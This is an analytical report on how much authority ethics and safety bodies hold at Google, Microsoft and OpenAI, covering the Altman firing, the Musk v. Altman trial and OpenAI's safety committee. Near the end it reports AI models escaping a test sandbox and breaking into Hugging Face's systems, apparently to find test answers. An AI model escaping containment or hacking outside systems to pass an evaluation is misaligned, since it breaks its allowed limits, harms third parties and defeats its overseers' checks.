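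In February 2025 Google rewrote the Principles and dropped the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. The weapons pledge had lasted almost seven years, but it was voluntary and Google was free to withdraw it. Google's later agreement with the US Department of War, which covers autonomous weapons, would have been hard to reconcile with the 2018 text.

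The Principles still have a formal place in product launches, guiding the expert reviews that AI launches undergo, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while other forums and central risk reviews handle the many applications built on those models. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about the longer term.

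A forum that approves releases can presumably refuse one, which gives it more formal authority than Gennai's reviewers had. But it belongs to the same lab that builds the models, so it may not be independent of the people who want to launch. Google describes how it tested Gemini 3, one of its main models, and why it judged the model safe to release, but an approval of this kind is only weak evidence of authority.

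In August 2026 Google prepared to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, said some members worried about their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Several asked to stay in DeepMind's research teams, and Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported internal concerns that the team would become worse at identifying risks in new models.

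Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on safety. A team in the global affairs division can still object to a release. The Responsible Innovation group was also in that division by early 2024, and its reviewers had been willing to recommend blocking Bard. Losing contact with the people who build Gemini would probably weaken a team more than being in global affairs, because testers who learn about a model too late can't ask for changes to it.

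### Microsoft's ethics bodies and the Bing chatbot

Microsoft divided its ethics work among several groups. Aether, a committee of researchers and engineers, advised senior leaders on difficult cases. The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, developed the company's policies. The Ethics and Society team trained product leaders and helped them design products responsibly.

These groups seem to have had some influence before the chatbot race. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, who helped lead Aether, said Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. In June 2022 Microsoft said it would retire features of its face analysis service meant to detect people's emotions, under its responsible AI rules. Both decisions had a commercial cost, but neither threatened a product central to the chief executive's plans.

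Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team, including Bing's, to adopt it. According to the Times, ethicists and other employees warned in writing several months before ChatGPT appeared that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking.

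Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow the policies of the Office of Responsible AI. Three people involved said that ethics experts working on the chatbot couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to build its systems, although transparency was one of Microsoft's principles. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the training data. Both statements could be true if the ethics experts were not among the key people.

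In October 2022, Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups. The few who remained joined the Bing team's daily meetings, and in December an AI executive, John Montgomery, told them in an email that their work was still vital. Microsoft released the new Bing on February 7, 2023. The ethics team then documented lingering concerns, including that users might become too dependent on the chatbot or mistake it for a person because it used "I" and emojis. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in mid-March.

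Most of Microsoft's ethics team had already moved when ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's success can't explain the whole breakup. Microsoft was trying to overtake Google in search, where Bing was a distant second, as Mollman (2023) noted. Its ethics staff were therefore under pressure because the company saw a chance to get ahead, whereas the pressure on Google's staff came from the fear of falling behind.

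In an internal email in March 2023, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run. His reasoning is close to that of the firm that skips review in the two-firm example.

Schillace was partly right that a company can fix problems later. Within two weeks of launching Bing's chatbot, Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges after the chatbot produced threats and declarations of love in long conversations. Undoing the effects of false information that people had already believed and spread would be much harder.

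Crampton defended Microsoft's approach by pointing out that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics and that experts from across the company had worked on Bing. Microsoft had also tried to make the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results. A good argument for spreading ethics work across product teams is that a person who attends a team's daily meetings can object to a decision while it is still easy to change, whereas a central office may hear about it just before launch.

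An ethics employee with daily access to a product team may answer to the manager whose launch she wants to delay. The last members of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had that access, and they still had unresolved concerns when Bing came out. It is also hard to tell from the number of ethics staff whether any of them can stop a release. Even the safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI reportedly had no chance to approve a test of GPT-4 in India before it began.

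### What ethics staff told researchers

The reports on Bard and Bing rely heavily on people who were worried enough to talk to journalists. Two interview studies cover more companies and more ordinary products, but do not name the companies.

One researcher conducted all 25 interviews for the study by Ali and colleagues over video, each lasting 30 to 70 minutes. The team had first spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022. Twenty-one interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI, and the other four worked in machine learning without that focus. Their employers ranged in size from about 6,000 people to hundreds of thousands. One of the study's four authors worked at Google Research.

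Interviewees also complained that product teams often consulted them too late. A team might come to them after it had trained a model, when improving the training data would mean missing the launch date. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary of the study, ethics staff sometimes asked for a delay and the manager in charge refused. Ethics staff also lacked money for work such as relabelling data, so they sometimes had to persuade a product team to pay for its own ethics work.

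The companies' numerical targets made this worse. One interviewee had interned at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof, and without it the company carried on as before. The rules effectively allowed a product unless ethics staff could produce evidence about harms that had not happened yet.

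Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness often asked what score they needed, perhaps 80 or 85 percent, and ethics staff usually had no agreed answer. Gennai suggested the same figures for Google's launches, which shows how easily a pass mark can depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. A sample of six personal contacts proves very little, but their replies are useful because they don't depend on ethics staff's view of their own importance.

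The second study, *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), reports interviews conducted during the chatbot race, from February to July 2023, with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so in the previous three years. They came from eight companies. Half of the interviewees worked for companies that mainly sold to other businesses and half for social media companies. Five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers looked for people close to product development and did not target legal or policy teams.

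Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's plans, but fixing it may mean delaying a launch or removing a feature. For example, one ethics team got a fairness measure added to the system its company used to compare versions of a product. A participant said including the measure was one thing and "having people take action on it is another". Many interviewees had little idea how product teams reached their final decisions.

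Formal release procedures gave ethics staff more leverage. These often began as optional reviews, and one participant recalled "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Some reviews later became compulsory with leadership's support, and had several checkpoints and named people who had to approve each stage. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms in advance. Ethics staff could require essential changes before a release, while less urgent ones could wait for a later version. A small minority of the people in Ali's study described a similar process, in which an early impact assessment could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Ali favoured this approach but warned that it could become a box-checking exercise.

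Companies could set aside even formal procedures when a launch was important enough. One applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told that it "doesn't matter what you find or what you think". In another case, the ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team considered the feature too attractive to restrict but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The compromise suggests that the ethics team had some operational authority, but only over parts of the product that mattered less commercially.

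Legal requirements gave ethics staff the most leverage. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. This fits the idea that a law can restore influence that competition takes away. But relying on legal requirements also narrowed what ethics staff worked on. Several saw their teams turn toward legal compliance and neglect problems that no law covered. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to start a project if it hurt the product and the company faced no legal risk.

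The study also helps explain why Google called Bard an "experiment" at launch. One participant supported their company's decision to market a new technology as very experimental, because this left room for mistakes and made release easier. Two others said people inside their companies already knew about some of the problems that dominated the news after generative AI launches, but the companies had not made fixing them a priority. Accurate warnings can therefore reach the right people without changing anything before launch.

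Not every ethics worker wants a veto. Many of those Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought their main job was to supply good analysis, and several seemed content to leave the decision to others. The applied scientist who had joined the rushed project was frustrated by compromises on ethics but thought product managers should have the final say, because a model must also be useful and affordable. This is a serious argument against giving ethics staff too much power, since a team that judges only harms might block products whose benefits are larger.

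Interviews are good for learning how a review works from day to day, including things a company would never put in a policy. They can't establish how often a company ignores its ethics staff, whether the staff were right, or what would have happened without them. Interviewees may exaggerate their own influence or their managers' indifference, and because they are unnamed, no one can check their stories against the products involved.

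Several of the most striking stories in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, including the rushed launch and the dispute over sensitive requests, come from that one applied scientist, so one person's account can shape the impression the study leaves. The scientist also described writing programs to scrape data from the company's own product because the product team had not provided proper access for testing. The wider finding about measuring and fixing is much better supported, since nearly half the participants contributed to it.

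Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. This figure doesn't measure how much authority auditors have, because companies sometimes have reason to reject even a good auditor's recommendation.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest a more direct measurement, which is to count how often a company approves a product update that exceeds its limit for bias. If managers approve almost every such update, the limit has little authority in practice. Frequent refusals would be much better evidence that the review matters, provided that nobody has quietly raised the limit.

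## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT set off the rush at Google and Microsoft, answered to a nonprofit board with far more formal authority than any ethics or safety body at those two companies. The board could dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

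### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon required more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the mission was supposed to come before investors' returns, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Karen Hao's history of the company.

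Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that OpenAI was fully independent, that Microsoft had no seat on its board, and that only the nonprofit would govern AGI. But Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

In November 2023 the board had six members, three of whom worked for OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. None of them owned shares in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's dismissal.

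The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission, and investors could not vote them out. Few governance bodies at AI companies have had a stronger formal position. But directors need to know what the company is doing to make good use of their power to dismiss a chief executive.

### What directors found out late

Much of what outsiders know about the firing comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several former directors and executives testified.

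Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

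Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that the launch had happened without anyone telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But Toner, who has no such tie to Musk, gave a similar account.

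OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "research preview", and management may not have thought the release important enough to bring to the board. That would be a better excuse for a single omission than for repeated ones. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure by then. Two months before the launch, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, complained in a document that the goal people cited most was $100 million in revenue. According to her, Altman thought "it didn't matter how we got to this number". Field described the document in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* after it became a trial exhibit.

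Another surprise involved the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up to review models before release. In 2022 Microsoft began testing GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on Bing users in India before the joint board had approved it. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, not from the trial. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

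Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. If so, Altman's silence at the meeting may have been innocent. The report is a little hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless Microsoft ignored the advice and told nobody. Either way, the Deployment Safety Board was responsible for reviewing the model but could not stop one of its founders from using it.

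A dispute over a later model did come up at the trial. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, without a safety review.

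It is less certain that the model skipped the review. Sutskever had included the episode in a memo to the independent directors, but he said in his deposition that he had heard it from Murati and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Even a completed review might not have been very thorough, since Toner recalled that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

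In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who rarely knows what the projects are worth ends up approving what the subordinate proposes. If their account is right, OpenAI's directors were in a worse position, because management launched ChatGPT without proposing it to them.

### Five days in November

Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He presented it in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it only to the independent directors because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

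On November 16, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever told Altman on a video call the next day. The board said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit.

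Murati soon began trying to bring Altman back. She told the directors she would continue as interim chief executive only if they could justify firing him. On Sunday, November 19, they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. In a statement that day, the board said Altman's behaviour had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Early on Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad".

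Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Bloomberg. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired. He later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026).

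On November 21 the board agreed to Altman's return. Toner and McCauley resigned as directors, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Taylor told staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

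### What outweighed the board's legal power

The board could decide who ran OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Much of the company's value was in its researchers' knowledge, and Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean that Microsoft had complete control. That overstates Microsoft's power, since it had been unable to prevent Altman's dismissal, but it could respond by hiring the researchers and depriving OpenAI of much of its value.

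Nadella's offer of jobs for everyone made it much safer for employees to leave together, and the letter showed them how many of their colleagues were willing to do it. A researcher who quits alone gives up a good job and perhaps some shares, while the company carries on. If almost everyone else is leaving, staying becomes the risky choice, because the company may collapse.

Employees also had a direct financial reason to want Altman back. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, giving many employees a chance to turn their shares into cash. The crisis put that sale in doubt, because investors had little reason to pay such a price for a company without its leader or most of its staff.

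This does not show that the letter was mainly about money, since many employees liked Altman and the board had given them almost no reason for firing him. Money does not decide everything for OpenAI's staff either. Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, told Fortune (2025) that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

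Employees never had to act on their threat to leave. Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so no one can know how many would have left. If the board had waited, it might have found that some were bluffing. Murati told Altman during the crisis that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

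If a company is dangerous under its current leader, a charity with a duty to humanity can reasonably argue that closing it may be better than letting him run it. But Microsoft's offer greatly weakened that argument, because if OpenAI had collapsed, many of the same people would have continued the same work with the same leader at an ordinary company, with no nonprofit above them. The board still had the power to destroy OpenAI, but using it might not have served the mission.

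The way the directors handled the dismissal also helped their opponents. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, fully investigated the complaints or given Altman a chance to answer them. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

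The board's choice of Murati as successor was a particular problem. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" without him. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Some of Murati's staff might have supported the dismissal if she had told them what she had told the directors, but the board had apparently not made sure beforehand that she would.

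Consulting Microsoft or senior staff in advance might have won some of them over, but it would also have given Altman time to organise, as Sutskever feared. The directors kept their plan secret, which let them remove Altman quickly but left them with few allies the day after. Murati has continued to defend her own choice, saying in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

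After the crisis, the nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive. The 2025 restructuring preserved its control over the company's directors and gave its safety committee explicit power to halt a release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). But directors who consider removing a popular chief executive now know that they could lose their own seats.

### Was it about safety?

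WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the directors fired Altman because trust between him and the board had broken down, not because they were worried about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

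This conclusion warrants caution because the committee that hired WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI also published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check them against the evidence. Zilis testified that the handling of the review troubled her more than anything else, because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. But a review designed only to flatter Altman would probably not have endorsed the board's statement about his candour. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor said the review also found that the old board had acted in good faith.

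The former directors' testimony fits the finding about trust fairly well. Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley described repeated crises and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. Murati, whose evidence had helped persuade the directors, called her own concerns "completely management related".

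Altman disputes their description of him. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He accepted that trust had broken down and said there had been a big difference of opinion.

Safety was also a factor in the firing. Sutskever had warned that Altman was neglecting the risks of AI, according to Fortune (2024). Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety procedures, as in Murati's story about the lawyers. McCauley said doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher. The dishonesty and safety explanations overlap, because directors cannot judge whether a product is safe if they cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about its safety review.

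However, in November 2023 the board was trying to replace the chief executive, not stop a product, and it was under no pressure from a rival's launch. The crisis is therefore good evidence about who could control OpenAI when the board and the staff disagreed, but weaker evidence about whether the board could block a release on safety grounds. Employees who revolted over Altman's firing might have accepted a three-month delay to a model, especially if the directors had explained it.

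### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, a few months before the crisis, OpenAI made a more specific commitment to safety. It announced a Superalignment team that would spend four years working out how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team.

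The wording made the promise smaller than it may sound. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 400 units two years later, the team's share would still be 20 units, or 5 percent of the total. Even so, it was a large commitment to research that would not soon produce anything to sell.

No independent body was responsible for enforcing the commitment, either. OpenAI did not publish a record of how much computing power the team received, and outsiders had no right to demand one. Until November 2023 Sutskever could at least raise the matter as a director, but he lost that position when Altman returned. In May 2024 he and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

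Rosie Campbell had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would gain too much power. She testified at the trial that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked the safety experience of those who had left. OpenAI dissolved her team too, in late 2024, and offered its members the chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do, and she testified that it would be hard to achieve OpenAI's mission without that work.

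Campbell was one of the twelve former employees who had filed the brief in Musk's case, so she had already taken a position on OpenAI's direction. She did not claim that OpenAI had stopped all safety work. Zico Kolter, who joined the board in August 2024, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that in his experience the company had not put profit first. Both could be right, because a company can employ many people to make its current products safer while cutting research on longer-term dangers.

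### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo some of the company's transactions. He also asked for up to $134 billion, according to Local News Matters.

Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about how a charity's board should behave. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model later proved safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His opinion depended on those assumptions, and the jury and the judge had to decide whether they were true.

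OpenAI's experts disagreed with Schizer about its structure. Daniel Hemel, a law professor, found that 92 percent of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. John Coates of Harvard Law School said Schizer was repeatedly mistaken, including about whether OpenAI's deals with Microsoft had been unfair to the nonprofit. Toner and McCauley had complained about how well the directors understood the business, and a court can learn little about that from a charity's legal control over its subsidiary.

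On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to settle these arguments. He had two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he knew about its plans for a for-profit business long before he went to court in 2024. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

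OpenAI therefore won because Musk had missed the deadline for suing. The court did not rule that the company had kept its directors properly informed, that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, or that the board had been wrong to fire Altman. A win for Musk would not have settled whether OpenAI's models were safe either, because his claims were about a charity's purpose and who had profited from it.

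## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to halt a release

Musk's trial also produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a newer body that can stop releases. It belongs to the nonprofit's board and, according to the news agency UNB, has four members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He said the committee deals with "the entire spectrum of safety", from weapons of mass destruction to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health.

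OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards for a model or halt its release. Neither Axon's advisers nor the Google employees who reviewed Bard had such a veto. OpenAI has also promised a state government that the committee will keep this power.

### The agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit kept the sole right to appoint the new company's directors. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charities with assets in the state, could have opposed the change. He agreed not to object in return for the commitments listed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained much the same terms.

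Under clause 8, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests or "any other interest". This duty is much stricter than usual, because PBC directors can normally weigh profit too. But clause 8 would not stop a director from voting to launch early if they sincerely believed that OpenAI serves its mission best by staying ahead of a less careful rival.

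The committee's power also depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in a review of OpenAI's compliance that the company has not published its interpretation. This coalition of advocacy groups considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public".

Clause 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit rather than the company, and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit and the company were to sign a contract agreeing to this. OpenAI has not published the contract or the 2024 board resolution that lists the committee's powers. The right is supposed to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was.

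The wording of the contract could make a large difference. If every release needs the SSC's approval, a model has to wait until the members have examined it. If the members can only step in to object, a launch goes ahead whenever they are too busy or too poorly informed to do so.

Clause 10 bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings and receive whatever safety information its directors receive. This partly addresses Toner's and McCauley's complaints about the old board. But the right to information covers only what management shares with the company's board, so it would not have helped with the launch of ChatGPT.

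The clause applies only to the chair. In September 2026 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. If the SSC still has four members, three of them also sit on the board of the company whose releases the committee can halt.

Clause 11 confirms that the SSC can require safeguards, up to and including a halt, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore stop the release of a model that has passed every test in OpenAI's safety framework. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the clause does not require his consent.

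These promises are harder to drop than Google's pledge on weapons was. The attorney general can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and a lawsuit takes far longer than a product launch. The attorney general also has to find out about a breach first, and he relies largely on what OpenAI tells him, though he can meet senior company staff every quarter and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

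### How a release normally gets approved

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. It covers models that could give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or the development of more powerful AI. A model that reaches the High level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

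Employees first test a new model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may then intervene.

Suppose a model scores just below High for cyberattacks but often lies to users about what it has done. The framework might not require extra safeguards, and the chief executive could approve the release, but the SSC could still stop it under clause 11.

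The SSC comes last in this process, when the company may already have told customers about the model and set a launch date. If the committee first hears of a problem then, it has to cancel other people's plans. Its job would be easier if it could raise questions while staff were still testing, and Kolter's testimony suggests that it sometimes does.

The framework is out of date. OpenAI last revised it in April 2025, before the restructuring, although it provides for a review at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, it does not reflect the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release, so the agreement with California is a better guide to what the committee can do.

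### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the SSC had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking questions or wanting more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

If OpenAI released a model later because the SSC asked for more time, the committee had operational authority in that case. Kolter has an interest in making his committee look effective, but he was under oath, and OpenAI's staff would know if he had invented the delays. He also mentioned a final review, which suggests that at least some releases wait for the SSC and that its right of approval is more than a formality.

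Kolter did not say which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why, and it is unclear whether he meant the period before or after the restructuring. He could have been describing a two-day delay to a minor update so the committee could read a missing report, or a two-month delay to a flagship model while a competitor launched. Either would show some influence, but the second would show much more.

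The lack of pushback is hard to interpret as well. Management may have accepted the SSC's right to decide. It may also have had little reason to argue, if the delays were short or the models weren't ready anyway. A dispute that the committee won would be stronger evidence of its authority.

The delays from requests for information are significant because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior loses control. The SSC seems to have avoided this, at least in the cases Kolter described, by making the company wait until the committee's members had the information.

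### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI delayed or paused work on several models in the months after Kolter testified. It first postponed its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, after the US government raised concerns about cybersecurity, and the White House cleared the launch in July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). As far as anyone outside knows, the SSC had little to do with this delay.

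OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out of that environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

Employees had several chances to stop the tests earlier. One team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the models' activity caused an outage on July 4, staff made repairs and restarted the tests within days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

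Nobody has shown that the SSC knew about any of these warnings. The people who could have stopped the tests were engineers and security staff, and some of them lacked important information. Those who led the response to the July outage did not know how much the models had been communicating with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company was too slow to escalate warnings and promises clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it".

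The incident showed a limit of the power to halt a release. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the SSC would have had no launch to block. The committee's remit also covers the safety of model development, and clause 9 gives it an approval right there. But development involves many small decisions every day, and four directors can't review each one. They would have to insist on good rules and make sure serious warnings reach them.

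OpenAI (2026) said that after the incident the SSC was overseeing the company's investigation and receiving regular briefings on new security controls, which slowed research. OpenAI also planned to review the findings with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. Overseeing an investigation gives directors a good opportunity to demand changes, but OpenAI did not say that they had ordered any of the controls, and a briefing alone does not give them a say in the decision.

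### Who paused Astra?

Astra, OpenAI's next main model, was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. But on August 6, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability, a level no OpenAI model had reached before. The next day, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

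On August 18, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success. The company was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

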